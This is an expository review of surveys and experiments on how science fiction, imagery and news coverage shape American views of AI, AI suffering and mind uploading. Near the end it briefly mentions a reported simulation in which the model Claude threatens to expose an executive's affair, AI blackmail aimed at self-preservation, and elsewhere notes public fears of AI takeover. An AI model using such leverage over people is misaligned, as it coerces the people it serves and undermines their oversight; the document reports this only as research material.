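In February 2024, researchers surveyed 1,015 American adults about uploading human minds to a computer and terraforming (changing another planet so that people can live on it). Both technologies so far exist only in fiction and speculation. Respondents said how often they watched science fiction, how immersed they felt when they did, whether they supported developing each technology, and how likely they thought it was to arrive. The researchers controlled for age, gender, education, politics, religion and general viewing habits, among other things.

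| | Support for uploading | Belief that uploading is likely | Support for terraforming | Belief that terraforming is likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching science fiction, apart from immersion | Higher | No clear link | No clear link | No clear link |
| Feeling immersed in it | No clear link | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Watching, including any link through immersion | Higher | No clear link | Higher | Higher |
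| Following science and technology news | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher |

People who watched more science fiction were more supportive of mind uploading, despite episodes like "White Christmas". Immersion, the survey's measure of transportation, didn't account for their support, but it was associated with believing that uploading would happen. The links were modest, with each step up a four-step scale of viewing associated with about 0.3 points more support on a scale from 0 to 4.

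Here too, viewers may be choosing stories about things they already like. The measure of immersion also partly reflects how often people watch science fiction, because anyone who watched it less than a few times a month scored zero. And the researchers didn't ask which programmes people had seen. *Black Mirror* also includes "San Junipero", in which two dead lovers are happily reunited in a simulation, and a fan of that episode might want the same.

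These respondents were not asked whether an uploaded mind could suffer. A respondent could support uploading because she expects it to be pleasant, or because she hasn't considered that someone might put the copies to work.

### Last of 16 concerns

Other surveys have asked about suffering directly. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making, asked 403 Americans how much each of 16 possible problems with AI concerned them. AI suffering came last, according to Travis M.'s *Study Report*. It was the only problem with an average rating below "somewhat concerned", and the gap between it and the other 15 was too large to be explained by sampling error. Misinformation came first, weaponised drones sixth and superintelligence 13th.

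Travis M. suggests two explanations. People may think AI suffering is unlikely or impossible, especially as few famous people talk about it, or they may think an AI wouldn't matter morally even if it did suffer. These doubts call for different stories. "Lena" might help with the first by giving readers a reason to think a machine could feel, but someone with the second doubt could accept everything in the story and still not care.

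About half of the respondents saw only a one-sentence definition of each problem, while the others also read a longer description with examples. The longer description of AI suffering raised the possibility of billions of enslaved AIs and a huge moral catastrophe. Across all 16 problems, concern was 0.14 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4 among those who read the longer descriptions, a difference that could easily be chance. This is weak evidence against the idea that vivid details change minds. It is even weaker evidence about fiction, because a paragraph of argument has no character for a reader to follow, and the average could hide a change on one topic.

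The Sentience Institute, a research organisation that studies which beings people include in their moral circles, runs the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The most recent published figures, in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026), are from late 2024, although *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions a 2025 wave. In a nationally representative sample of 1,099 American adults, 17 percent thought sentient AIs already existed, 45 percent thought they didn't and 38 percent weren't sure. Asked whether sentient AI was possible at all, 35 percent said yes and 25 percent said no.

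In the sample, 66 percent supported a ban on developing sentient AI, up from 62 percent in 2023 and 58 percent in 2021. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) gives 69 percent for the earlier waves, perhaps from a differently worded question, and reports that 38 percent supported legal rights for sentient AI. Sentience Institute's *Public opinion on AI safety* says that moral concern for AIs rose between 2021 and 2023, but so did expectations of harm from AI.

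Support for banning sentient AI is a bad measure of sympathy for it, because people can want a ban out of fear, as someone might who has read about AM but not about Acevedo. This may explain why so many people would ban sentient AI even though Clearer Thinking's respondents cared so little about its suffering.

In AIMS, Pauketat and colleagues also found that people who more often read or watched material about AI had more moral concern for it. Their question combined films, comics, news, product descriptions and academic papers, so the result doesn't show what fiction contributed. The researchers also gave the survey to 1,510 people from Prolific, a website that recruits volunteers for studies. This group had seen more of the material but had less moral concern for AI than the other respondents, so other differences between people evidently matter more.

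### When people imagine being the machine

In *Extending Perspective Taking to Non-Human Animals and Artificial Entities*, Ladak, Wilks and Anthis (2023) had 273 Americans read a story very like "Lena", about a software copy of a human brain that works in a factory under unpleasant conditions. The work damages it psychologically, and its owners shut it down when it becomes obsolete. The researchers told one group to imagine how the copy felt, told another to stay objective, and gave a third no instructions.

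Telling readers to imagine the copy's feelings made no difference to their moral concern. They averaged 3.95 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.04 for readers told to stay objective and 4.05 for those given no instructions. Readers told to imagine the copy's feelings reported more compassion than those told to stay objective, and more compassionate readers had more moral concern. Ladak and colleagues suggest that trying to be objective might have increased concern in some other way, cancelling out the effect of compassion. It's also possible that compassionate people are more concerned about everything, in which case making someone briefly more compassionate might not change her views.

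All three groups read the story, so the experiment tested the effect of the instruction, not the story. Readers also found the story hard to believe, rating it 2.51 out of 5, compared with 4.32 for a similar article about a farmed pig from another of the researchers' studies. Chiang and Spielberg have far longer to overcome disbelief. The readers came from Prolific, whose users seem to care less about AI than Americans in general.

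In *Diversity Training With Robots*, Wullenkord and Eyssel (2022) showed 55 people in Germany, mostly students, a picture of a small humanoid robot called NAO and asked them to write a story about its day. Some had to take the robot's point of view, some had to avoid stereotypes about robots, and the rest could write what they liked. In one gloomy story, the owner loses interest within minutes and puts the robot back in a dark corner.

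The claim in the study's title that perspective-taking "backfires" is too strong. People who wrote from the robot's point of view were about as anxious about robots as those who wrote freely (3.53 and 3.63 out of 7), while those who avoided stereotypes were the least anxious (2.71). Two of the groups had fewer than 20 people, so a larger study could easily produce different results. The researchers also measured whether people liked or feared robots, not whether they thought it wrong to hurt one, and someone who is nervous around robots may still object to hurting them.

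Better evidence that a story can help comes from *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, in which Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015) asked people to strike a small robotic toy bug. They told some participants that the bug was called Frank, that his favourite colour was red and that he liked to play. Kate Darling says in Science Friday's *How Strong Is The Human-Robot Bond?* that people hesitated more when they knew about Frank. She told Lalji (2015), in *Can We Learn About Empathy From Torturing Robots?*, that the story had a huge effect on highly empathic people, while the others "didn't care either way."

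A couple of sentences can make some people hesitate to hit a toy, but only those who were already easily moved. If fiction about machines works the same way, it will mostly affect such viewers. Robot characters may also be harder to sympathise with than human ones. In another study, 46 university students listened to a robot tell stories and felt more empathy for the human characters than for the robot ones.

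People can hesitate to hurt a machine without believing that it feels. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) describes an experiment by Allen and Caviola in which people could earn more money by harming an AI. On average, they harmed it in about 1.8 of 3 rounds. They didn't think it was sentient, but many who held back said that harming it was "just wrong" or a sign of bad character. The paper describes this as reluctance, although people harmed the AI in most rounds.

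None of these experiments compared a published story about a suffering machine with no story. Pauketat says the Sentience Institute is studying the effects of narratives about AI, which might provide this comparison.

### Are viewers learning to pity the wrong machines?

One objection to these stories is that they train people to respond to features unrelated to suffering. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) cite a review which found that moral concern for artificial beings increases when they look human, seem to have minds or respond verbally to harm. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) likewise lists appearance and displays of emotion among the things that affect how much mind people see in an AI. A company could give its billing software a child's face and a trembling voice without making it feel any more than before. If a parcel-sorting program could suffer, people would probably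 not notice. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* warns about both mistakes and adds that people often mistreat animals they recognise as sentient.

Defenders of fiction can reply that the best of these stories don't depend on looks. Acevedo's copy in "Lena" has no face, and Spielberg shows the crowd's mistake in *A.I.* so that viewers can notice it. Nobody knows for certain which features make a machine able to suffer, so it's hard to say exactly whose sympathy is misplaced. But a face is unlikely to be one of them, since an engineer can add or remove it without changing the rest of the machine. Far more people have seen *A.I.* than have read "Lena", so the objection is strongest for the stories with the largest audiences.

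A second defence is that most people encounter the question only through fiction. Many scholars may have come to it that way too. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) searched academic and other writing on the moral standing of artificial beings and found that 37.4 percent of the items mentioned science fiction and 26.3 percent mentioned Asimov. Many of these works may only have borrowed a familiar example, though, and their authors aren't typical of the public.

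The public no longer encounters the question of machine suffering only in fiction. In the representative AIMS sample from late 2024, 29 percent had talked with a robot or an AI, 34 percent had discussed the subject with friends or family, and 13 percent had seen someone abuse a robot in a video clip or other visual media. A person whose companion chatbot tells her it is lonely has a harder question to answer than Spielberg's audience does, because no scriptwriter has decided whether the chatbot is telling the truth.

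## Do people who watch more science fiction think differently about AI?

In a poll published in October 2026 by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52 percent of Americans felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2026, up from 37 percent in 2021.

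Some people mention films when they explain their worries about AI. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, a report on the AP-NORC poll, quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, who brought up *The Terminator* and said people relate to it. But his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, which the film doesn't depict.

The public's worries about AI also don't much resemble film plots. In an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers and 65 percent saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Human extinction came last, at 33 percent. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that more Americans worry about people using AI to harm others than about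 AI harming people on its own. The numbers depend heavily on wording. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 percent concerned about a potential threat to human survival, but people can be concerned about a threat they consider unlikely.

Films might still have raised the extinction figure from 10 percent to 33 while leaving it at the bottom of the list. But *The Terminator* came out in 1984, so it can't easily explain a rise since 2021. Researchers looking for an influence must at least ask the same people what they watch and what they think of AI.

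### What comes to mind

In March 2020, NORC interviewed a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults for Brewer and colleagues, and it interviewed 1,205 of them again that autumn. In March, the interviewers asked people what first came to mind when they thought about AI. Two coders then sorted the answers into categories, and some answers fitted more than one.

| First thing that came to mind | People | Share |
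|---|---|---|
| Science and technology in general, such as robots or computers | 935 | 48% |
| AI as a Pandora's box, such as a takeover or mass surveillance | 260 | 13% |
| A science fiction portrayal | 203 | 11% |
| A particular product or use, such as Alexa | 174 | 9% |
| AI as social progress | 172 | 9% |

Only 35 people, fewer than 2 percent of the sample, named *The Terminator* or Skynet. More people named Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Fifteen people named *I, Robot* or its star, Will Smith, and 10 named HAL or *2001*. These figures probably understate how many people had a film in mind, because some of the 554 people who gave answers about robots may have been picturing one from a film.

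People who named a science fiction portrayal, such as "Terminator", supported AI about as much as otherwise similar people who didn't. The frames from the first section predicted support much better. On a scale from 0 to 4, support was 0.26 points lower among people who described AI as a Pandora's box (for example, "it will take over the world") and 0.39 points higher among people who described it as progress, each compared with similar people who didn't. Only about 1 percent of respondents gave an answer that fitted both the Pandora's box and science fiction categories. Someone who answers "HAL" may fear machines like HAL, or may just be naming the most famous computer they can think of.

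People who watched more science fiction were more likely to name a portrayal of AI from it, with the odds rising by about a third for each step up in viewing. They were no more likely than other people to describe AI as progress or as a Pandora's box. This is decent evidence that science fiction supplies some of the words and pictures people use for AI, but it doesn't suggest that the genre makes them more worried.

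### Six months in 2020

To see whether watching science fiction changed people's minds about AI, Brewer and colleagues used how often people watched it in March to predict their support for AI in the autumn. They controlled for each person's support in March, age, education, politics, religion and several other factors. Respondents reported how often they watched science fiction shows and films on a four-point scale, from less than a few times a month (0) to nearly every day (3).

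Each step up in science fiction viewing went with 0.02 points more support in the autumn, which is too little to distinguish from zero. Each step up in following technology news went with 0.10 points more, so someone who followed it nearly every day ended up about 0.3 points more supportive than a similar person who rarely did.

Brewer and colleagues think news had this effect because it was mostly favorable to AI. In 114 American news stories about AI from the same months, 55 percent presented it as progress and 33 percent as a Pandora's box, which is consistent with the loudness hypothesis. One favorable story described doctors using AI against the coronavirus, so the pandemic may have made AI look unusually helpful that year.

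The result for science fiction makes a large average effect over those six months unlikely. Given the margin of error, the heaviest viewers could have moved anywhere from about 0.1 points down to about 0.2 points up, relative to the lightest. But six months is a short time to look for the effects of a genre that people have watched all their lives. The method measures change from March 2020, so it would miss any fear that someone already had from watching *The Terminator* in 1991.

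The March answers on their own could reveal older effects like this one, but Brewer and colleagues found no clear link between viewing and support there either. However, answers from a single survey are much more open to self-selection, where people choose what to watch partly because of what they already think.

Self-selection can hide a real effect as well as create a false one. Suppose science fiction fans are 0.2 points more favourable to AI than other people before seeing any films about it, and the films then make them 0.2 points less favourable. A survey would find no difference between fans and everyone else, even though the films had lowered the fans' opinion of AI. Surveying the same people twice helps because researchers can compare each person's later answer with their earlier one, but fans may also have been changing their minds for reasons unrelated to what they watched.

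### News and conversation

An average effect near zero could also mean that science fiction moves some people one way and others the opposite way. Brewer and colleagues tested this by checking whether the link between viewing and support depended on how often people followed technology news and how often they talked about technology with family, friends or co-workers. They measured both on the same four-step scale as viewing. In their results, the difference in autumn support that goes with one more step of viewing is:

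0.02 + 0.06 × news − 0.09 × talk

For a person who follows technology news nearly every day (a score of 3) but rarely talks about technology (a score of 0), one more step of science fiction viewing is associated with 0.20 points more support (0.02 + 0.18). For a person who talks about technology nearly every day but rarely follows the news, it is associated with 0.25 points less support (0.02 − 0.27).

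| Follows technology news | Talks about technology | One more step of viewing | From rare viewing to nearly every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly every day | Rarely | +0.20 | +0.60 |
| Rarely | Rarely | +0.02 | +0.06 |
| Nearly every day | Nearly every day | −0.07 | −0.21 |
| Rarely | Nearly every day | −0.25 | −0.75 |

The researchers' own predictions closely match the extreme cases. Among keen followers of technology news, they predicted support of 2.30 for people who rarely watched science fiction and 2.89 for regular viewers. Among people who talked about technology nearly every day, they predicted 2.48 for those who rarely watched it and 1.77 for regular viewers.

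Three-quarters of a point is a big difference on a scale of 0 to 4, but few people can be close to that corner of the table, because someone who discusses technology every day will usually follow some news about it. For a person who discusses technology and follows news about it an average amount, the formula gives about 0.01, which is practically nothing.

The combinations also do little to explain people's opinions. The researchers' basic model accounted for 48.5 percent of the variation in autumn support. Adding every combination of viewing, news and talk, including one that didn't involve science fiction, raised this to 49.3 percent. Brewer and colleagues warn against overstating the result.

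The researchers had predicted that news would make science fiction fans more favourable, because positive coverage would make the friendly machines in films seem more believable and the menacing ones less so. They hadn't predicted which way conversation would shift fans' views. Afterwards they suggested that menacing machines give people more to talk about than helpful ones do. This is plausible, but the survey didn't ask what anyone talked about. People who talk about technology every day without following the news might instead be complaining about new software at work.

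### Why other surveys disagree

*A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), the Hungarian literature review mentioned in the first section, describes a survey with a different result. In 2015 Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,541 Americans. People who watched more science fiction were more afraid of autonomous robots and AI. The link was moderate and remained after the researchers accounted for demographic differences.

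The two results don't necessarily conflict. Liang and Lee measured fear, while Brewer and colleagues measured support, and people can support a technology they fear. Liang and Lee also questioned people only once, so their result is more open to self-selection. Perhaps people who already find robots unsettling enjoy unsettling films about them.

The link also seems to depend on which technology researchers ask about. Heavy viewers of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons in Young and Carpenter's survey, but more supportive of mind uploading in the survey described in the previous section. Someone could easily hold both views, so asking only whether people support "AI" may miss much of what they learn from films.

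A winter 2016–17 survey of 1,600 Americans about human genome editing shows how this could happen. People who paid more attention to science fiction thought genome editing was more likely to bring both benefits, such as curing diseases, and harms, such as discrimination. They were neither more nor less inclined to agree that it "messes with nature" or lets humans play God. If science fiction has a similar effect on beliefs about AI, a fan might expect AI both to cure cancer and to escape human control. She could then give a middling answer about whether she supports AI, and Brewer and colleagues' index would show no change even though she had come to expect much greater benefits and harms.

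Liberals and conservatives in the genome-editing survey also held more similar views if they paid a lot of attention to science fiction. These liberals were more negative about the technology than other liberals, and these conservatives were less negative than other conservatives. Cultivation researchers call this mainstreaming, and think it happens because heavy viewers of every kind absorb the same picture of the world. Mainstreaming would leave average opinion unchanged if the two groups moved by similar amounts in opposite directions. But respondents were surveyed only once, so the results can't show whether science fiction changed their views, and the survey found no such convergence between more and less religious people.

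The viewing questions are also crude. Brewer and colleagues gave the same score to everyone who watched science fiction less than a few times a month. That group includes people who dislike the genre and people who watched *The Terminator* repeatedly as teenagers but rarely watch science fiction now. At the top of the scale, a *Star Trek* fan and a *Black Mirror* fan both score 3. If *Star Trek* makes the first fan fonder of AI and *Black Mirror* makes the second more afraid, the two effects can cancel out in the results. Errors of this kind usually make a real link look weaker than it is, so a result near zero is weaker evidence against a link than it would be if the survey had recorded what people actually watched.

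Pintér contrasts such surveys with the many theoretical essays in which dystopian stories simply frighten people. The surveys do undermine those essays. But he also concludes from Brewer and colleagues' results that science fiction can either inspire or frighten people, depending on what else they read and discuss. These combinations explained less than 1 percent of the variation, which is weak support for his conclusion. Small or nonexistent effects would fit much of the same evidence, and Pintér notes that there are few experiments and no studies of long-term effects.

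### Do people know where their ideas came from?

Researchers can also ask people where they learned about AI. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a poll in which 58 percent of American respondents said they got information about AI from films, television and social media. The figure is hard to use because it combines fiction such as *Ex Machina* with television news and social media posts.

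They also cite a 2016 CBS News poll in which only 19 percent said they had seen none of several films about AI, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. With so few non-viewers, it is difficult to study the effect of having seen such films at all, and many of those non-viewers must have known roughly what happens in *The Terminator* from jokes and news reports. Researchers can compare heavy viewers with light ones, but if the story has already influenced nearly everybody, that influence won't appear as a difference between the two groups.

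Pintér summarises a study by Karim Nader and colleagues, first published in 2022, that combined focus groups with an online survey of Americans. When asked to describe AI in one word, 11 percent of respondents mentioned a fictional AI such as HAL or R2-D2 from *Star Wars*, the same share as in Brewer and colleagues' survey. Respondents thought most films and video games showed AI as both good and bad, and they rated *Black Mirror* the most realistic, at 56.9 percent. Pintér thinks this shows how science fiction forms Americans' ideas about AI. But people may call *Black Mirror* realistic because it resembles phones and social networks they already know, which would mean that real technology is shaping their opinion of the programme.

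People may remember where they first heard of AI without knowing how that source affected their opinions. *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice* describes discussions among patients and members of the public about AI in health care. Participants thought that popular culture gave people misconceptions that could frighten or confuse them. One said they had probably first learned about AI from Arnold Schwarzenegger's films, which made it seem like "a fantasy world". The films apparently made AI seem unreal to this participant rather than dangerous. If a survey had asked only where people got their ideas, this answer would have counted as evidence of Hollywood's influence, and readers might well have assumed that the films had made the participant fear AI.

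People also mention films for reasons other than believing them. Pintér describes research by Emma Hughes and Jenny Kitzinger, who ran 20 focus groups in Britain and 45 follow-up interviews about genetically modified crops, stem cells and nanotechnology. Participants often brought up science fiction, but many did so ironically or as shorthand for a worry they already had. Theusch may have been doing the same with *The Terminator*, since he had a good reason to worry about AI without it.

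Kitzinger later argued that scientists blame science fiction for public fear of a technology so that they can avoid answering objections to it. Her accusation won't fit every scientist, but it is a good reason to ask for evidence when somebody says that films explain public opinion. In an Italian survey that Pintér covers, for example, people born between 1997 and 2003 were much more afraid of AI than older people, and the researchers put this down partly to dystopian series and films such as *Black Mirror*. Young Americans have become more worried too, but another possible explanation is concern about jobs. The share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 to 73 percent between 2024 and 2026, according to Pew Research Center.

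### Surveys from before ChatGPT

All the viewing surveys described here, except the one on mind uploading, took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. When Brewer and colleagues asked people what AI brought to mind, hardly anyone had had a long conversation with a machine. People can now compare HAL with a program they use at work. This may weaken the influence of films, because people have better information, or strengthen it, because a story about a talking computer no longer seems far-fetched.

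Experience of AI does go with somewhat different fears. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek report on Chapman University's yearly survey of American fears, gives figures from April 2026. Among people who used AI at least once a week, 46 percent were afraid that it would harm the political process, compared with 55 percent of those who never used it. Self-selection is a problem here too, since people who fear AI may avoid it. (The article's headline announces that AI has entered the ten greatest fears for the first time, but it was also the first time the researchers had included questions specifically about fears of AI.)

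Some patterns from 2020 have since reversed. In Brewer and colleagues' data, Republicans were less supportive of AI than Democrats. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in September 2026, 53 percent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 percent of Republicans. The questions differ, but a change of this size suggests the links between viewing and opinion may have changed too.

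News about AI also seems to have become darker. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, which compared American opinion in 2024 and 2025, refers to the media's growing focus on the dangers of AI. The public's strongest concern in that study was unintended consequences, but the researchers say future work should test whether media coverage causes such views. Repeating the 2020 survey would be a good test of Brewer and colleagues' explanation. If people who follow technology news grew more favourable because the coverage was flattering, they should now be growing less favourable, and news should no longer make science fiction fans warmer towards AI.

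## Do stories and images about AI change opinions in experiments?

Because researchers decide at random who sees what, an experiment can separate the effects of science fiction from people's reasons for watching it, which surveys can't fully do.

Most experiments on opinions about AI use a phrase, a picture, a headline or a short article rather than fiction. A headline warning that AI could wipe out humanity makes roughly the same claim as *The Terminator*, but it has no plot or characters, and people read it in a few seconds. It might have less effect than a film because it is so short, or more because readers take it as fact, and an experiment that only tests headlines can't show which.

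Researchers often give the size of an effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. If one group scores 0.2 standard deviations higher than another, a random person from that group will give a higher answer than a random person from the other about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. For a difference of 0.5, the figure is about 64 percent.

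### A film about a friendly robot

In *Meaning Through Fiction* (2016), Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two feature films from 2012. In *Robot and Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia makes friends with the robot that looks after him. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, three journalists go to interview the inventor of a time machine. Both are science fiction films set in the near future and last about an hour and a half, and the students found them equally absorbing, but only *Robot and Frank* has a robot in a main role.

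Afterwards the students rated, from 1 to 5, how clear an idea they had of robots that care for elderly people, how well such robots fitted their own principles, and how willing they would be to use one. Those who had seen *Robot and Frank* scored 1.00 point higher on clarity, a large difference. When the researchers asked again about 16 days later, the difference was still 0.97 points.

Students could gain a clearer idea of such robots without approving of them more. One of the clarity statements was that the student could name several chores such a robot might do for elderly people, which should be easy to agree with after watching a robot look after an old man for an hour and a half. Willingness to use a robot was only 0.16 points higher among those who had seen the robot film, and 0.12 points higher after the delay. Given the margin of error, the true effect straight after the film could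 be anything from a fall of about 0.3 points to a rise of about 0.7. With fewer than 30 students per film, the experiment was likely to detect only effects of at least three-quarters of a standard deviation.

Appel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the film made students more accepting of robots by an indirect route. The film gave them a clearer idea of the robots, those with a clearer idea felt that robots fitted their principles better, and those who felt this were more willing to use one. The researchers multiply the three steps:

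1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79 = 0.30

But the total effect was only 0.16, and 0.03 of that didn't pass through either clarity or principles. The remaining routes must therefore have lowered willingness by about 0.17. Perhaps some students understood better what a care robot would do and liked the idea less, as Appel and colleagues suggest. The last two steps are also only correlations, because the researchers randomly assigned the films but not the students' feelings. A student who already liked robots might have found it easier both to picture one in the house and to want one.

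The experiment is fairly good evidence that a film can teach people what a new machine is for, and that they remember it two weeks later. This fits the survey evidence that people get some of their pictures of AI from science fiction. The experiment gives little evidence on whether a film changes what people want, and none on fear, since the robot is friendly and nobody asked the students about danger. The researchers accept that a film about a technology that punishes human arrogance might have the opposite effect.

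A futuristic setting may also weaken a story's influence. Appel and colleagues cite experiments by David Rapp and others in which people used information from a story to answer questions about the real world, but did so less when the story was fantastic than when it had an ordinary setting. A viewer might therefore pick up a false belief about hospitals from a medical drama more easily than a false belief about computers from *2001*.

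### Reminding people of killer robots

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested the effect of much less exposure to fiction in their 2018 experiment on autonomous weapons. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of various hit films and television series they had seen, including several with killer robots, but didn't show them any films. Half got these questions before the ones about weapons, and half got them afterwards.

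In the sample as a whole, reminding people of films made no more difference than the phrase "killer robots" did. But according to the researchers' article in Good Authority, heavy viewers of science fiction, who were more opposed than others, were even more so when the questions about films came first. Only the most devoted viewers reacted this way. The article calls the effect strong but doesn't give its size.

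The greater opposition among fans is only a correlation, like those in the previous section. But the extra opposition among fans who had just thought about films is stronger, experimental evidence that fiction can affect a political opinion, because the researchers randomised the order of the questions.

However, this evidence comes from a small group. If one in ten respondents counted as a devoted viewer, each half of the sample would have contained only about 50 of them, and researchers who look at enough subgroups will eventually find an effect in one by chance. Respondents who had just ticked *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* and *RoboCop* before getting a question about armed robots may also have guessed what the survey was about, and fans may have been especially inclined to give the answer they thought the researchers expected.

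If the effect is real, the reminder presumably works only on people who have seen many of the films. Seeing one or two can't be enough, since most Americans have seen at least one film about dangerous AI. Carpenter and Young also asked people to explain their views in their own words. Most gave moral, philosophical or tactical reasons, and few mentioned science fiction. The researchers infer that people object mainly to the weapons themselves. This seems likely, although people don't always know where their opinions come from.

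### Skynet and Siri

People can look at a picture from a film as quickly as they can read a phrase, but the picture might convey more of the film's mood. Bingaman and colleagues tested this in the same March 2020 survey that asked 1,936 Americans what AI brought to mind. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. Some then read a sentence saying that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems, some read one saying that it could "spell the end of humanity", some read both, and the rest read neither.

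The researchers combined each of these versions with one of three sets of pictures or with no pictures. One set showed the Skynet logo, a Terminator and Ultron, the villain of a Marvel film. Another showed an Amazon smart speaker and the logo of Siri, Apple's voice assistant. The third showed two real household robots.

The menacing pictures had no clear effect of their own. Average support for AI, on a scale from 0 to 4, was 2.59 among people who read the hopeful sentence, 2.41 among those who read the frightening one, 2.55 among those who read both and 2.50 among those who read neither. The only clear difference was between the hopeful and the frightening sentence. The researchers put it at 0.17 standard deviations and measured it moments after people had read the sentence.

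Pictures did seem to matter in combination with text. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who got the hopeful sentence with the Siri and Amazon pictures, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who got the frightening sentence with the Skynet and Ultron pictures. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people who aren't sure what a picture implies about AI can use the sentence to interpret it. For example, a Terminator that may just look like a film poster next to a neutral definition can illustrate the danger when it appears with a warning about the end of humanity.

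That explanation makes sense, but the gap of about half a point overstates the effect. These two combinations had the highest and lowest scores of 16, each with about 120 people. Even if neither the sentences nor the pictures had any effect, the highest and lowest of 16 groups of that size would typically differ by about 0.3 points. The researchers also hadn't predicted a pattern, only asked whether there would be one. Someone should repeat the experiment with just these two combinations and the two mismatched ones.

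### Headlines and articles

Warnings without fiction have produced larger effects, at least when they were longer than a sentence. In May 2024, researchers gave about 3,000 Americans either a short definition of AI or the definition followed by one of two made-up news articles, each a little over 400 words long. One article described the benefits of AI for health, jobs, public safety and education. The other covered the same subjects but warned, for example, that students might never learn to write and that the authorities might use AI to spy on people.

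Support for developing AI, measured on a scale from 1 to 7, was 0.67 points lower among people who read the gloomy article than among those who read only the definition. The cheerful article raised support by 0.24 points. The gap between the two articles was therefore 0.91 points, or 15 percent of the length of the scale. In Bingaman and colleagues' experiment, the gap between the hopeful and the frightening sentence was under 5 percent.

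The gloomy article also raised the importance people placed on federal regulation of AI by 0.21 points. It increased agreement by 0.31 points that scientists should understand all the possible problems before releasing more AI applications, and it slightly lowered trust in science generally. The cheerful article changed none of these three. So bad news seems to have moved people more than good news, and it affected their views on policy as well as their mood.

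Two features of the experiment make its figures less certain. First, the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but this filter didn't apply to the comparison group, who read only the definition. The remaining article readers may therefore have been more patient or more interested in AI than the comparison group. Second, each article made several points, so it is unclear which of them changed opinions. The gloomy article was mostly about everyday harms, and a reader could become more worried about schools without thinking about a machine uprising.

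Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi looked at extinction more directly in a 2025 study. They ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Some participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, others about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, and others about benefits.

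Hoes and Gilardi tested a common complaint about films and campaigners, that talk of the apocalypse distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of one, but no less concerned about present harms. Whatever they had read, people worried more about present harms than about extinction. The university's account doesn't include how large the changes were or how long they lasted.

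The result counts against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry. But a person filling in a survey can say that she is very worried about both bias and extinction without having to choose between them. Newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time, so distraction could still happen there. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, likewise says that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A tougher test would be to have individuals divide $100 between research on present harms and research on extinction.

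### The Doomsday packet

People often complain that journalists write about AI as if it were a person, saying that models "think" and "decide". If this language makes readers imagine HAL, ordinary reporting could have the same effects as science fiction. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, with 718 Americans who had no background in computer science. Each participant read seven or eight pages of articles about language models or recommendation systems, which suggest what to buy or watch. Half read versions full of verbs normally used for people, and the other half read the same articles rewritten so that, for example, people used the model to produce something instead of the model creating it.

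The wording made almost no difference. The researchers compared the two versions on 13 measures, including who is to blame for harm, whether people might lose control of AI and whether it will replace doctors and teachers. The evidence favoured no difference on 12 measures and was inconclusive on the other. Young and Carpenter's result for "killer robots" was similar. Wording may still matter in other settings. In a German experiment with 862 people, readers of a news-style article trusted AI somewhat more when the article described it in machine-like terms.

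Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people what they called the Doomsday packet, to check that an hour or less of reading could change anyone's mind at all. It contained a paper on catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google so that he could warn about AI, and a report by Anthropic on a simulation in which its model Claude threatens to reveal an executive's affair. None of this is fiction in the usual sense, but readers may well have responded to the blackmail as a story, because it has a villain, a victim and a secret.

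After reading the packet, people became more pessimistic about AI's effect on society. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had changed than if they hadn't, a ratio called a Bayes factor. The readers also seemed to lose confidence in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of 37. Their views on who was responsible for harm and on whether AI would replace workers hardly changed, so they hadn't simply become more negative about everything.

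The result for safety testing is less convincing than its Bayes factor suggests, because people answered different questions before and after. One question beforehand was how far testing could stop an AI system being hacked, while one afterward was how far it could prevent false statements. If people think false statements are harder to prevent, their average score would fall even if their opinions hadn't changed. The question about society was the same both times, so it doesn't have this problem.

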